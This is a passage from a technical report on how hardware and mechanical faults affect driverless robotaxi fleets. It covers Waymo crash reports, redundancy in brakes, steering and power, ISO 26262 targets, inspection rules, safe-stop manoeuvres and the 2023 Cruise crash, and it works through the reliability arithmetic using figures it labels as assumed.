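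As a rough estimate from Choi's counts, an operator that replaced every tyre before its tread wore down to 4/32 of an inch would reduce the number of tyres on cars with a tyre problem by about 44%, if the new tyres did as well as the less worn ones in the survey. The real benefit could be smaller, because Choi counts some bald and underinflated tyres as tyre problems in themselves, so part of the link between wear and problems is true by definition.

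Maintenance can also introduce faults. If a set of tyres lasts 40,000 miles, a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year needs about 20,000 new tyres a year. Each replacement removes a worn tyre, but the mechanic may tighten the wheel nuts incorrectly. The survey can't show whether a fleet's depot would make this mistake more or less often than an ordinary garage.

Choi also found more tyre problems than expected when the driver had rarely driven the car before, and suggests that such drivers pay less attention to the tyres. A robotaxi has no regular driver to notice a new vibration or a pull to one side, so depot staff and the car's diagnostics have to detect these.

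Robotaxis are usually newer than the average car, but insurance data suggest that this makes only a modest difference. In a study of 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims than human-driven cars in general and 86% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The newer human-driven cars must have had about 14% fewer claims than human-driven cars in general. If mechanical faults cause only about 2% of crashes, having fewer of them can't explain most of that gap. Automatic braking and differences between the drivers are more likely explanations. Robotaxis also accumulate mileage quickly. A car that entered service two years ago may already have covered 100,000 miles.

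### Parts that ordinary cars do not have

The crash survey does not cover the extra sensors, computers, power supplies and motors of a driverless car, because human drivers operated the steering wheel and pedals in the cars surveyed.

Suppose the self-driving equipment adds 50 parts to each car and each part fails once in a million hours of driving. A part would then fail every 20,000 hours of driving, and the 4,000-car fleet, which drives 6.7 million hours a year, would have about 335 of these faults a year. The fleet would have one resulting crash every three years if one in a thousand faults led to a crash, and more than three a year if one in a hundred did.

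If engineers add a backup for each of the 50 parts, the number of faults doubles to about 670 a year. Far fewer of those faults should end in a crash, provided the backups work when needed. A fleet with more redundancy can therefore have more faults and still be safer, so the number of faults in its workshop records is a poor measure of its risk.

### Faults in crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, the regulator wanted the reports mainly to identify defects and decide on recalls. The companies write the crash descriptions themselves. Several reports from Waymo describe mechanical faults or damage.

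At least three driverless Waymo cars lost a wheel in 2025. NHTSA's *Report 30270-9806* (2025) describes a car in San Francisco in January that lost a rear wheel at 23 mph. The wheel rolled into a parked car and a parked motorcycle. NHTSA's *Report 30270-11003* (2025) describes a car in Austin in May that lost a front wheel at 34 mph. The car's underside hit the road, and the passenger reported a minor injury. NHTSA's *Report 30270-11591* (2025) describes a car in Los Angeles in August that lost a rear wheel at 22 mph. The wheel rolled across the oncoming lanes and hit a kerb.

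None of the three reports explains why the wheel came off. All three cars were 2024 Jaguar I-Paces, so the cases could share a cause, such as a faulty part or a workshop mistake, or they could be unrelated. Three cases in Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles is about one per 90 million miles. At that rate, the 4,000-car fleet would lose a wheel about twice a year. The real rate is higher if there were other cases.

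Road debris can damage a well-maintained car. In Los Angeles in April 2026, a Waymo car ran over debris at 19 mph, its front left tyre deflated and a vehicle had to be towed, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-14831* (2026). NHTSA's *Report 30270-10558* (2025) describes a car that hit a piece of metal at 65 mph in Scottsdale, Arizona, and whose tyre deflated immediately. A test driver was in the car, and Waymo reported no injuries.

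Sometimes the car's response leads to the collision. NHTSA's *Report 30270-14579* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Mountain View, California, that hit debris with its front right tyre, slowed to a stop in its lane and turned on its hazard lights. Another car then hit it from behind. Sorting crashes only by type of impact would class this one as a rear-end collision and could miss the damage that led to it.

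Other people's vehicles also have mechanical faults. In Phoenix in May 2025, a front wheel came off an SUV and rolled into the path of a Waymo car travelling at 33 mph, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-10674* (2025). In the same month, a pickup truck in Portola Valley, California, lost a rear tyre, which bounced off a barrier towards a Waymo car travelling behind the truck at 53 mph, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-10660* (2025). Neither report mentions an injury. Waymo could not have prevented either fault with better maintenance, though its software might sometimes avoid a loose wheel.

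These reports show what can go wrong, but not how often parts fail. If a steering motor fails and the car parks safely, for example, there is no crash to report.

### A bound from single-vehicle crashes

A car that loses its steering or bursts a tyre may leave the road and hit a tree or a wall. The rate of single-vehicle crashes therefore gives some information about how often mechanical faults cause crashes. Waymo reports no single-vehicle crashes with an airbag deployment in its 271.3 million miles, compared with 54 expected from its human benchmark.

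When no crash has occurred, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is about three divided by the distance driven. Here that is 3 / 271.3 million miles, or about 0.011 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.20 for human drivers. The limit covers single-vehicle airbag crashes from every cause, so it also applies to those caused by mechanical faults.

This is only limited reassurance about the cars' mechanical condition, because mechanical faults would account for few of the 54 crashes even in ordinary cars. If they caused 2%, the expected number would be 1.1. The true share may be a little higher, since half of the tyre-related crashes in the US survey involved only one vehicle, compared with 31% of the others. If the same pattern holds for all mechanical faults, they cause about 3% of single-vehicle crashes, and the expected number is 1.7. So even if faults caused such crashes as often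 in Waymo's cars as in ordinary ones, there would be an 18% to 34% chance that none of the 54 was caused by a fault.

So the record is mostly evidence that Waymo's software rarely drives a working car off the road. It cannot show that mechanical faults are less dangerous in Waymo's cars than in ordinary ones, but it is some evidence that they are not much more dangerous. The upper limit corresponds to three crashes, about 1.7 to 2.8 times the number expected from mechanical faults at the human rate. If the extra equipment and heavy use had made such crashes five times as common, Waymo would almost certainly have had at least one.

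Less severe crashes are more common. Waymo reports two single-vehicle crashes with an injury, against 72 expected. The Austin case may be one of them, because the passenger reported an injury and the car hit nothing but the road. If mechanical faults caused 3% of the 72 expected crashes, they would account for about two, so this record also fits a fleet whose mechanical faults are about as dangerous as those of ordinary cars. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.

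The bound also leaves out many ways a mechanical fault can hurt somebody. It doesn't include the collision in Mountain View, where another car hit the stopped Waymo, or a loose wheel that injures a pedestrian without setting off an airbag. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and a burst tyre or a lost wheel is more dangerous at motorway speed. The record comes from cars that are only a few years old. If their steering joints begin to wear out at 200,000 miles, the crashes could start after a long period without any.

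If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, 4,000 cars could have about two single-vehicle airbag crashes a year at the upper limit of 0.011 per million miles. The 20,000 cars that Waymo plans to operate could have about 11.

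## What the vehicle can do when a part fails

Whether a broken part leads to a crash depends largely on what still works afterwards. A robotaxi that loses one camera may see enough with the others to finish its trip, but one that loses a front wheel can barely steer, even with perfect software. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) names the possible responses to a fault. A fail-operational system carries on as before, a fail-degraded system carries on with reduced performance, and a fail-safe system brings the car to a stop.

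*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Simão Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) models a driverless car and assigns a response to each kind of fault. The modeled car has eight sensors, two computers, two network paths, two power supplies and four actuators, the devices that steer the car and apply the brakes. The table shows these responses beside the backups Waymo lists for its own cars.

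| Function | Backup in Waymo's cars | Response to a failure in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | A full second braking system | Stop |
| Steering | A second motor with its own controllers and power | Stop |
| Power supply | Independent sources for the critical systems | Drive on, degraded |
| Computing | A second computer | Drive on, degraded |
| Sensing | Overlapping cameras, lidar and radar | Drive on, degraded |
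| Tyres, wheels, hubs, suspension | None listed | Not in the model |

The model car also stops if messages on its internal network take too long to arrive. These responses are assumptions in a synthetic example, and another engineer could reasonably choose differently. For example, in the model, a car with one computer left keeps driving while a car with one braking system left stops, even though neither has a backup for the part that remains.

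Kröger and Brettin found that regulations don't specify what to do after a partial failure, such as the loss of a backup power supply. The EU rules leave the procedure after a minimal risk manoeuvre to the manufacturer's operating manual.

### Braking and steering

If the power assistance for the brakes fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still slow the car by pressing the pedal harder. A driverless car has no one to do this, so it needs a second powered braking system. Waymo says its own can bring the car to a safe stop, which is a more modest aim than finishing the trip.

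A backup may brake less hard than the main system. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) lists five ways to slow a modern truck, which perform differently: the ordinary friction brakes, the parking brake, the engine, valves that constrict the exhaust pipe and, in a hybrid, the electric motor. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² from 40 mph stops in 23 metres. If its backup manages only 3 m/s², it needs 53 metres, and to stop within 23 it would have to drive no faster than 26 mph. So even an operator that let its cars continue on their backup brakes would have to make them drive more slowly.

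*Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (2024) describes a last resort for a car that loses all its electronics. A piston holds hydraulic fluid under pressure, and a severe failure releases that pressure onto the brakes. While the electronics still work, they keep adjusting how hard the car would brake if they failed at that moment. The braking therefore suits the traffic at the time of the failure, but the car can't adjust it afterwards if, for example, somebody steps into the road.

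Waymo's second steering motor has separate controllers and power supplies, so an electronic fault in one motor should leave the other working. If the first motor fails in a bend, the second has to take over before the car drifts out of its lane. In a conventional layout, both motors move the same steering rack, so neither could steer the car if the rack jammed.

Brakes can also steer a car, because braking the left wheels harder than the right ones turns it to the left. The survey *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control* (2021) cites research on this method as a backup for self-driving cars, and on the limits of a related method that sends different amounts of drive force to the left and right wheels. Steering with the brakes slows the car, so it is better suited to reaching the side of the road than to finishing a trip. It also can't serve as a backup if a fault disables both the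 steering system and the brakes.

### Power, computing and sensing

Steering, brakes and computers all need electricity, so a power fault can spread to other functions. Automotive Fleet reports that Daimler duplicated the low-voltage power and the network, as well as the brakes and steering, in a driverless truck it developed to Waymo's specifications. In Simão Ferreira and Fallahi's model, a car that loses one of its two power paths may drive on, but a car that also loses a braking channel must stop. The right response to a power fault therefore depends on the wiring, because losing a path that fed one of two brake controllers also removes a braking channel.

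Waymo lists a second computer that always runs in the background and stops the car safely if the main one fails. Its newest computer has a different design, which Waymo (2026) compares to two independent engines that normally run in parallel as one unit, each able to take over if the other has a fault. If the software normally uses the capacity of both halves, losing one leaves it with less computing power, and the car may have to drive more slowly. The computer also uses the vehicle's liquid cooling system, so a coolant leak could overheat both halves unless they have separate cooling circuits.

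The vehicle also needs logic that determines when to switch from one system to the other. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, warns that this logic can fail in its own ways, and that research on driving algorithms tends to neglect these failures. For example, the logic could shut down a working computer or keep using a broken one.

Sensors overlap, but one kind can't fully replace another. Simão Ferreira and Fallahi assume that in fog, cameras keep 45% of their daytime performance, lidar 60% and radar 90%. Radar is also the best of the three at measuring how fast another vehicle is moving. If all the radars fail in fog, the model car can't judge the speed of traffic ahead well enough to meet the requirement for degraded driving. The original design passed every test only after the car was set to stop, rather than drive on, in response to some sensor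 failures, including the loss of all cameras, all lidars or all radars. A real system could make the response depend on the weather, so that a car that had lost its radar would finish its trip on a clear day but stop in fog.

Waymo's cars also have an independent collision-avoidance system that monitors the road ahead and behind, and can slow or stop the car if the main system doesn't respond. Two motion sensors track the car's movement and check each other, and either can take over from the other. A disagreement between them indicates a fault, but the car needs another source, such as its wheel speeds, to determine which sensor is right.

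### Parts without a backup

Each corner of a car has a single tyre, wheel, hub and set of suspension arms. If one of these parts breaks, the other three corners still work, but they can't hold up the fourth. Losing a wheel also removes its share of the braking and may damage a brake hose or a sensor cable.

The response depends on how quickly the part fails. With a slow puncture, the pressure monitor can warn the system early enough for the car to drive slowly to a safe place. A burst tyre calls for a controlled stop, although run-flat tyres have stiff sidewalls that carry the car for a limited distance without air. A car that loses a wheel will stop soon whatever the software does, as in the Austin case, where the underside hit the road.

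If a hub cracks, a second steering motor or computer can only help by keeping the car under control while it stops. Engineers therefore have to make parts like this strong enough, and the operator has to find damage before it becomes a failure.

### The hardware targets in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Werling and colleagues assign class D to an extreme steering movement that takes the car out of its lane, because even a driver with both hands on the wheel could not correct it.

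Engineers measure hardware failure rates in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. Chipmaker Texas Instruments (2020) and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) both give the target for class D as no more than 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The target for classes B and C is 100 FIT.

The target applies to each safety goal, such as "the car must not lose its brakes", not to the whole car. All the parts that serve a goal share its target. In one example, a control unit uses 3 of the 10 FIT, which leaves 7 for the sensors, wiring and motors. At exactly 10⁻⁸ per hour, the 4,000-car fleet, which drives 6.7 million hours a year, would violate one such goal about once in 15 years. If each car had ten such goals, all at the limit, the fleet would have about two violations every three years. If each violation killed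 one person, hardware failures alone would use up the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

Class D sets two further targets for the design. At least 99% of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware must come from faults that cannot violate the goal on their own, either because they are harmless or because a safety mechanism catches them. Of the remaining failure rate, at least 90% must come from faults that don't stay hidden. Engineers derive the overall rate from fault trees, which are diagrams that start from a dangerous outcome and work down to the combinations of broken parts that could produce it. The result is a calculated estimate, as In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* makes clear.

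The standard leaves out much of what can break on a robotaxi. According to ISO (2018), it covers electrical and electronic systems, and offers only a framework for considering mechanical, hydraulic and pneumatic ones. A cracked hub therefore doesn't count towards the 10 FIT. Nor does a fire, unless an electronic malfunction directly causes it. The calculation also excludes systematic failures, such as a design error in a chip. Werling and colleagues point out that the standard deals with potholes only if the system description already includes a requirement about them, such as slowing down for bad roads.

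The analysis also leaves out some combinations of faults. According to *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), ISO 26262 treats combinations of three or more faults as safe unless the safety concept requires otherwise. Pairs of faults need closer study, based on how likely the pair is and whether the two faults depend on each other.

*Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) explains that the target is an average over the operating life of the system. The usual calculation assumes that each part fails at a constant rate as it ages, but *SISSA* (2024) uses a "bathtub curve", on which failures are common in new parts, become rarer, and rise again as the parts wear out. A private car that drives 12,000 miles a year at an average of 30 mph runs for 6,000 hours in 15 years. A robotaxi that drives 50,000 miles a year at the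 same speed reaches 6,000 hours in about three and a half years. If the robotaxi uses electronics from ordinary cars, the operator needs to know whether the constant rate still holds beyond 6,000 hours.

### Two brake channels

The value of a backup depends on how independent it is and how soon the car discovers that it has failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car has two brake channels and each fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail within the same hour is

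10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

That is a hundred times better than the class D target. The fleet would lose both channels of a car in this way about once in 1,500 years.

Now suppose that 2% of channel failures have a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fluid, water in a shared connector or a mistake during a service. The rate at which the car loses all its brakes from shared causes is

0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

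which is 2,000 times the independent figure and 20 times the target. To meet the target, the designers would have to get the shared fraction below 0.1%, even if nothing else went wrong. They could use different types of brake, route the cables separately and have different mechanics service the two channels.

A hidden fault is another way to lose the protection. Suppose that the second channel can fail without any warning, and that only a check every 1,000 hours reveals it. A failure is equally likely at any time between two checks, so it stays hidden for 500 hours on average. The probability that the backup is already dead at a given moment is then 10⁻⁵ × 500, or 0.5%. Multiplying by the rate at which the first channel fails gives

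0.005 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

This alone is five times the target. The total rate of complete brake loss from all three routes is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about 1.7 cars a year across the fleet.

More frequent checks reduce the hidden part of the risk in proportion. Each car in the fleet drives about 1,670 hours a year, which gives these results:

| Time between checks | Hours of driving | Rate from hidden faults, per hour |
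|---|---|---|
| One day | 4.6 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 90 days | 410 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Six months | 830 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

A daily check that tests the second channel nearly eliminates the risk from hidden faults. It does not reduce the rate of sudden failures from a shared cause, which remains 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, though an inspection might find contaminated fluid before it disables anything.

Adding a third channel doesn't always solve the problem either. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) studies a slightly altered version of a real Thyssenkrupp electric power steering unit, with three sensors that vote. The unit always detects a sensor that shuts down, but a sensor that drifts seems to work while giving a wrong reading, and the unit can detect this only by comparing it with the others. Once two sensors have drifted, they outvote the good one.

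The same arithmetic applies to whether a car should keep driving after it detects a failure. The probability that the second brake channel fails independently is about 5 in a million during another half-hour of driving and about 3 in 100 million during a ten-second stop. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) uses ten seconds as an example of how long a system should keep its core functions after a fault, and examines how limits on the time in a degraded state affect reliability. If the failures are independent, even half an hour adds little risk. The better reason to stop is that whatever disabled the first channel may be about to disable the second.

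### Detecting faults without a driver

Self-diagnosis works best on parts that produce an electrical signal. The car can compare the commanded steering angle with the actual one, or detect that a pump is drawing too much current. A backup is harder to monitor because it may sit unused for months. The operator could have each car brake using only its backup brakes before it leaves the depot, which would reveal a failed backup within a day.

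A driverless car also has nobody at the wheel to feel a vibration, hear a worn bearing or smell a hot brake. A passenger in the back seat may notice, but doesn't know how the car normally feels and may not report it. Sensors can detect some of these symptoms. The motion sensors that track the car's position could pick up the shaking of a loose wheel, and a dragging brake makes the car use more energy than it should. But someone has to program the system to look for these signs and test that it recognises them.

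More sensitive diagnostics also raise more false alarms. With two channels per car, the fleet in the brake example has about 130 channel failures a year. Suppose the diagnostics catch them all but also raise one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving. The fleet would then have 6,700 false alarms a year, and only about 2% of all alarms would be real. If the cars stopped in traffic for each alarm, the needless stops might cause more harm than the faults.

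### Inspection

An inspection can prevent a failure only if it happens after the damage becomes visible and before the part breaks. Suppose a badly tightened wheel works loose over 2,000 miles. If a robotaxi drives 137 miles a day, a daily inspector has about 14 chances to find the problem. If inspections are 90 days apart, the car drives more than 12,000 miles between them, so the wheel would probably come off before the next one.

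German law sets the schedule for maintenance and inspection. Under the regulation for autonomous vehicles, which Verkehrslexikon reproduces, the operator must check each vehicle every day before service. After a test drive to activate the systems, the operator checks the brakes, steering, lights, tyres and wheels, chassis, sensors and other safety systems, including the parts that have no backup. Every 90 days the operator must do the full check described in the manufacturer's handbook, and every six months the vehicle needs an official inspection. The regulation also requires the operator to delete maintenance and inspection reports after six months. Unless the operator keeps separate statistics, it loses the records that would show how failure rates change as the cars age.

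Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association, objects to parts of this schedule. Its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) calls the fixed 90-day check disproportionate, arguing that the cars monitor their software and sensors continuously and that the daily check covers wear and defects. Bitkom would let manufacturers set the interval. It would also drop the compulsory test drive because, it says, modern systems test themselves.

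The argument is strong for electronics, which a computer can test more often than a mechanic can. It is weaker for hubs and suspension arms, where Bitkom itself relies on the daily check. If that check is thorough, a fixed 90-day check may add little, although a mechanic with the car on a lift can find cracks that a quick look in the yard would miss. The legal purpose of the test drive is to activate the systems, but a mechanic on board could also feel a vibration that the diagnostics had missed.

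International rules are still at an early stage. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working group on periodic vehicle inspections is developing its approach to automated vehicles.

The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), which sets inspection standards for trucks in North America, has gone further with a programme for driverless trucks. The driver of an ordinary truck inspects it before a trip, and officers may stop it on the road for another inspection. Under the driverless programme, as described in slides from CVSA (2025), trained staff of the trucking company do the pre-trip inspection, and the truck may leave only if it has no defects. Those staff must complete a 40-hour course and pass an exam, according to Overdrive's *CVSA launches new autonomous truck inspection program*.

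In return, officers stop the truck less often. CVSA supports this only if the truck can report by radio that it has passed the inspection and that its automated driving system is working. Officers may still stop it for an imminent hazard. Fleet Maintenance quotes an industry representative who expects inspections at least once every 24 hours. The company's own inspectors will check each truck far more often than officers did, but they work for a business that loses money while a truck stands still.

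Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, tested the procedure with the Texas Department of Transportation and completed 1,000 inspections in 12 months, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA and Kodiak remove autonomous trucking’s inspection hurdle*. That is about three a day, which is enough to show that a company can run the procedure but not how many breakdowns the inspections prevented.

Robotaxi operators could adopt the same approach, but it takes a lot of labour. A truck inspection takes 30 to 40 minutes, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Spending that long on every car in the 4,000-car fleet each day would take 250 to 330 inspectors working eight-hour shifts. A car has fewer wheels and no air brakes or trailer coupling, so ten minutes might be enough, but that would still take more than 80 inspectors.

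## Stopping safely after a fault

Inspections can't find every fault before a trip, so some cars will have to stop on the road. Such a stop has five steps: the car detects the fault, chooses a manoeuvre, carries it out, stands still, and then either drives on or is taken away. A car can complete the first four steps well and still be in danger if nobody comes for it.

*Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) sets minimum requirements for the stopping manoeuvre. It does not cover how a car detects a fault and decides to stop, because so many events can trigger a stop and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. Once the manoeuvre starts, the system cannot return to normal driving automatically. The aim is to stop in the "safest achievable way", which is often not the fastest. The car may break a traffic rule to do so, for example by stopping in its lane.

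A fault can also disable the whole automated driving system. For that case, ISO describes a separate vehicle function, called a failure mitigation strategy, that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path.

### Choosing where to stop

The standard covers two ways of stopping in a traffic lane. In a straight stop, the car brakes without steering to follow the lane. If it braked gently from 100 km/h on a motorway bend with a radius of one kilometre, it would end up about 8 metres, or more than two lanes, to the side of its intended path. In an in-lane stop, the car also steers to stay in its lane, but it still blocks the traffic behind it.

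A draft second part of the standard covers stopping on the road shoulder. This is usually the safest place to stop, but also the hardest to reach. The car may have to cross another lane, so it needs working steering, enough speed and a view of the traffic beside it. The faults that make a stop most urgent can therefore also prevent the car from reaching the shoulder.

The British Standards Institution's guide *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025) advises developers to grade the risk of each manoeuvre and each stopping place, then choose the pair with the lowest combined risk. The choice depends heavily on what triggered the stop. The table shows why, using invented figures (deaths per million stops) for a car in the middle lane of a motorway.

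| Fault | Stopping place | Risk of the manoeuvre | Risk while standing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two power supplies fails | Lane | 10 | 1,500 | 1,510 |
| One of two power supplies fails | Hard shoulder | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Steering cuts in and out | Lane | 50 | 1,500 | 1,550 |
| Steering cuts in and out | Hard shoulder | 2,000 | 20 | 2,020 |

A car that has lost a power supply should pull onto the shoulder, but one with unreliable steering should stop in its lane. The lane is a bad place to stop, but the car might swerve into other traffic on the way to the shoulder. If the car misdiagnoses the fault, it will choose the wrong place to stop.

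### How much harm do stops cause?

According to Kröger and Brettin, *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (2021) proposes judging stops by how often they happen, how dangerous the position is and how quickly somebody resolves the situation. These factors lead to a formula for the deaths per hour of driving that result from cars standing in traffic:

H = n × q × t × k × d

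Here n is the number of stops per hour of driving, q is the share of stops that end in a live lane (one that traffic is using), t is how many minutes the car stands there, k is how many times per minute another vehicle hits it, and d is the number of deaths per collision. Almost none of these have good data, so most of the values below are assumptions.

| Term | City street | Motorway | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
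| Stops per hour (n) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| Share in a live lane (q) | 50% | 20% | Assumed |
| Minutes exposed (t) | 20 | 30 | City value partly from a real case, motorway value assumed |
| Collisions per minute (k) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed |
| Deaths per collision (d) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | Assumed |
| **Deaths per hour (H)** | **10⁻¹⁰** | **3 × 10⁻⁸** | Calculated |

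The value for n comes from the earlier example of 50 extra parts with a backup for each. In that example, the 4,000-car fleet had about 670 faults a year, or one per 10,000 hours. The table assumes that the car stops for every fault.

The table uses an exposure time of 20 minutes on a city street, based on a San Francisco collision involving the robotaxi company Cruise. A law firm's investigation published by Cruise (2024) found that support staff reached the scene within 10 to 15 minutes, and moving a broken car takes longer. On a motorway, other drivers and traffic managers may not learn of the stopped car for some time. A research summary from CEDR, the association of European road directors, reports that dedicated detection of stopped vehicles on open highways is limited. A robotaxi can report its own position unless the fault has cut off its power or radio.

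The evidence for k is only indirect. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed an investigation into Cruise, found that none of the stranded-car incidents it reviewed had led to a crash or injury. It also found that the risk depends heavily on where the car stands and whether its hazard lights come on. It doesn't give the number of incidents, which we would need to calculate a rate. With the city values in the table, another vehicle would hit about one in 500 cars that stop in a live lane. A few hundred stops without a crash would therefore be unsurprising, and would be weak evidence about the risk on motorways.

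On these assumptions, stops on city streets use up 0.1% of the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, while stops on motorways use up 30%. If the true value of just one of the motorway assumptions were four times as high as assumed, stops alone would exceed the limit.

False alarms could have the same effect. At the rate assumed earlier, one per 1,000 hours, a car that stopped for every false alarm would stop eleven times as often as one that stopped only for real faults. This would raise the motorway figure to 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, more than three times the limit, and most of the harm would come from cars with nothing wrong with them.

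The formula leaves out harm during the manoeuvre, collisions on the shoulder, injuries to passengers who get out and walk along the road, and harm to people elsewhere. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless cars that stopped in bad places. In Austin in 2026, a car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until responders steered it out of the way. The car had not hit anyone, so a crash count would miss the case. Most of the incidents in the paper began with confused software or bad weather, and mature software should prevent many of them. But a car with a jammed steering rack could block the same street, and responders might be unable to move it.

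### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Pulling over is not always safer than staying put. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her underneath.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from the reports that Cruise had commissioned:

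| Seconds after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that it is already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes it begin a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

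Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car stayed where it was after some types of collision and pulled over to get out of traffic after many others. In this case the system wrongly classed a frontal collision as a side impact, so it pulled over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. According to Koopman, the engineering investigation found no hardware or software failure.

The car was stationary for only a twentieth of a second, too short a time for anyone to assess the scene. Koopman argues that it should have needed at least the remote staff's permission before it moved again. The formula supports this for city streets, where one more minute in a lane adds a 1 in 10 million chance of a death with the values in the table, so waiting for a person to look adds very little risk. On a motorway the same minute adds a 1 in 20,000 chance, so a rule that the car must always wait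 would be harder to defend.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems and changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. It estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which would mean 2 to 20 a year for a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year. The actual collision came after little more than five million miles. A collision that early has about a 39% chance of happening if the true rate is one in 10 million miles, but only 5% if it is one in 100 million, so the higher rate fits the record better.

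In this case, the car detected that it wasn't moving normally, but not that somebody was under it. A damaged wheel could produce similar signals, so a car with a suspected bad wheel has to rule out that it is dragging a person before it drives to the kerb.

### After the car has stopped

According to Kröger and Brettin, someone must still decide what to do with a car after it stops, and the rules give little guidance on that decision. Under the EU rules, a car may leave its position only after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause of the stop has gone. A car that stopped for a passing fog bank can meet this condition once the fog clears, but a car with a broken part must be repaired first. Kröger and Brettin found no guidance on how to get such a car off the road.

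Under German rules, a remote operator checks the manoeuvres that the car proposes for driving on, and accepts one or suggests another. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move a car that can't move by itself.

Kröger and Brettin drew a "scenario tree" for each of five of their nearly thirty reasons for a stop, to find out what an operator might face. They did this in two sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants. Each tree starts from a cause, such as a failed power supply, and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches an outcome. In most cases, the car could start its manoeuvre safely and reach a stop. In some, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or outside its design limits, which suggests that somebody outside the car may need to monitor it continuously. Many branches ended with the car temporarily returning to traffic, sometimes with part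 of its driving system still broken.

The trees don't include probabilities, so they show what can happen but not how often. Kröger and Brettin studied privately owned cars. A robotaxi company has a permanent control centre and more practice, but it also has to deal with more stranded cars, sometimes several at once.

The hardest case is a car that has stopped in a motorway lane because of a fault. The operator can leave it there, where another vehicle may hit it, or try to move it slowly to the shoulder. During the move, the fault could make the car swerve into the next lane, or the radio link could drop and leave the car in a more dangerous place. Drivers who have got used to the car being stationary may not expect it to move. Kröger and Brettin conclude that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable options, and that the choice could create legal problems.

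The formula can help the operator choose the less dangerous option, but that option may still be unacceptable. With the motorway values above, leaving the car in the lane for 28 more minutes carries a 1.4 in 1,000 chance of a death. If moving the car carried a 1 in 1,000 chance, moving it would be better but still very dangerous. In practice the operator would know neither number and would have to decide quickly, perhaps after hours without an incident. Most of the operator's information would come from the car's own sensors, which may be what failed.

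It would help if engineers and operators worked out such decisions in advance. For each fault and type of road, a company could specify when the car may move, how far, and who must approve it. The operator would still have to recognise the situation, but not weigh the risks from scratch.

### When the remote connection fails

Operators can help a stranded car only while the radio link works. Kröger and Brettin list a lost connection among the reasons for a stop, so a dead spot can both cause a stop and prevent an operator from ending it.

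Losing the link to a remote operator matters more when the operator is driving the car. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes from a distance, so if the link fails, nobody is driving unless the car can take over. A car with remote assistance still drives itself, and the operator only gives it advice, such as a suggested path.

A simple way for a remotely driven car to respond to a lost link is to brake to a standstill at once. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2026) simulated this response using about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of an urban street. When the driver behind took 1.5 seconds to react, 27% to 47% of the scenes ended in a rear-end collision, depending on how the simulation modelled that driver. When the remotely driven car braked half as hard, the share fell to 6–7%. These are shares of simulated scenes, many of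 them moments from the same pair of cars, so they don't predict real crash rates, but they suggest that an automatic emergency stop is a poor default response to a lost link.

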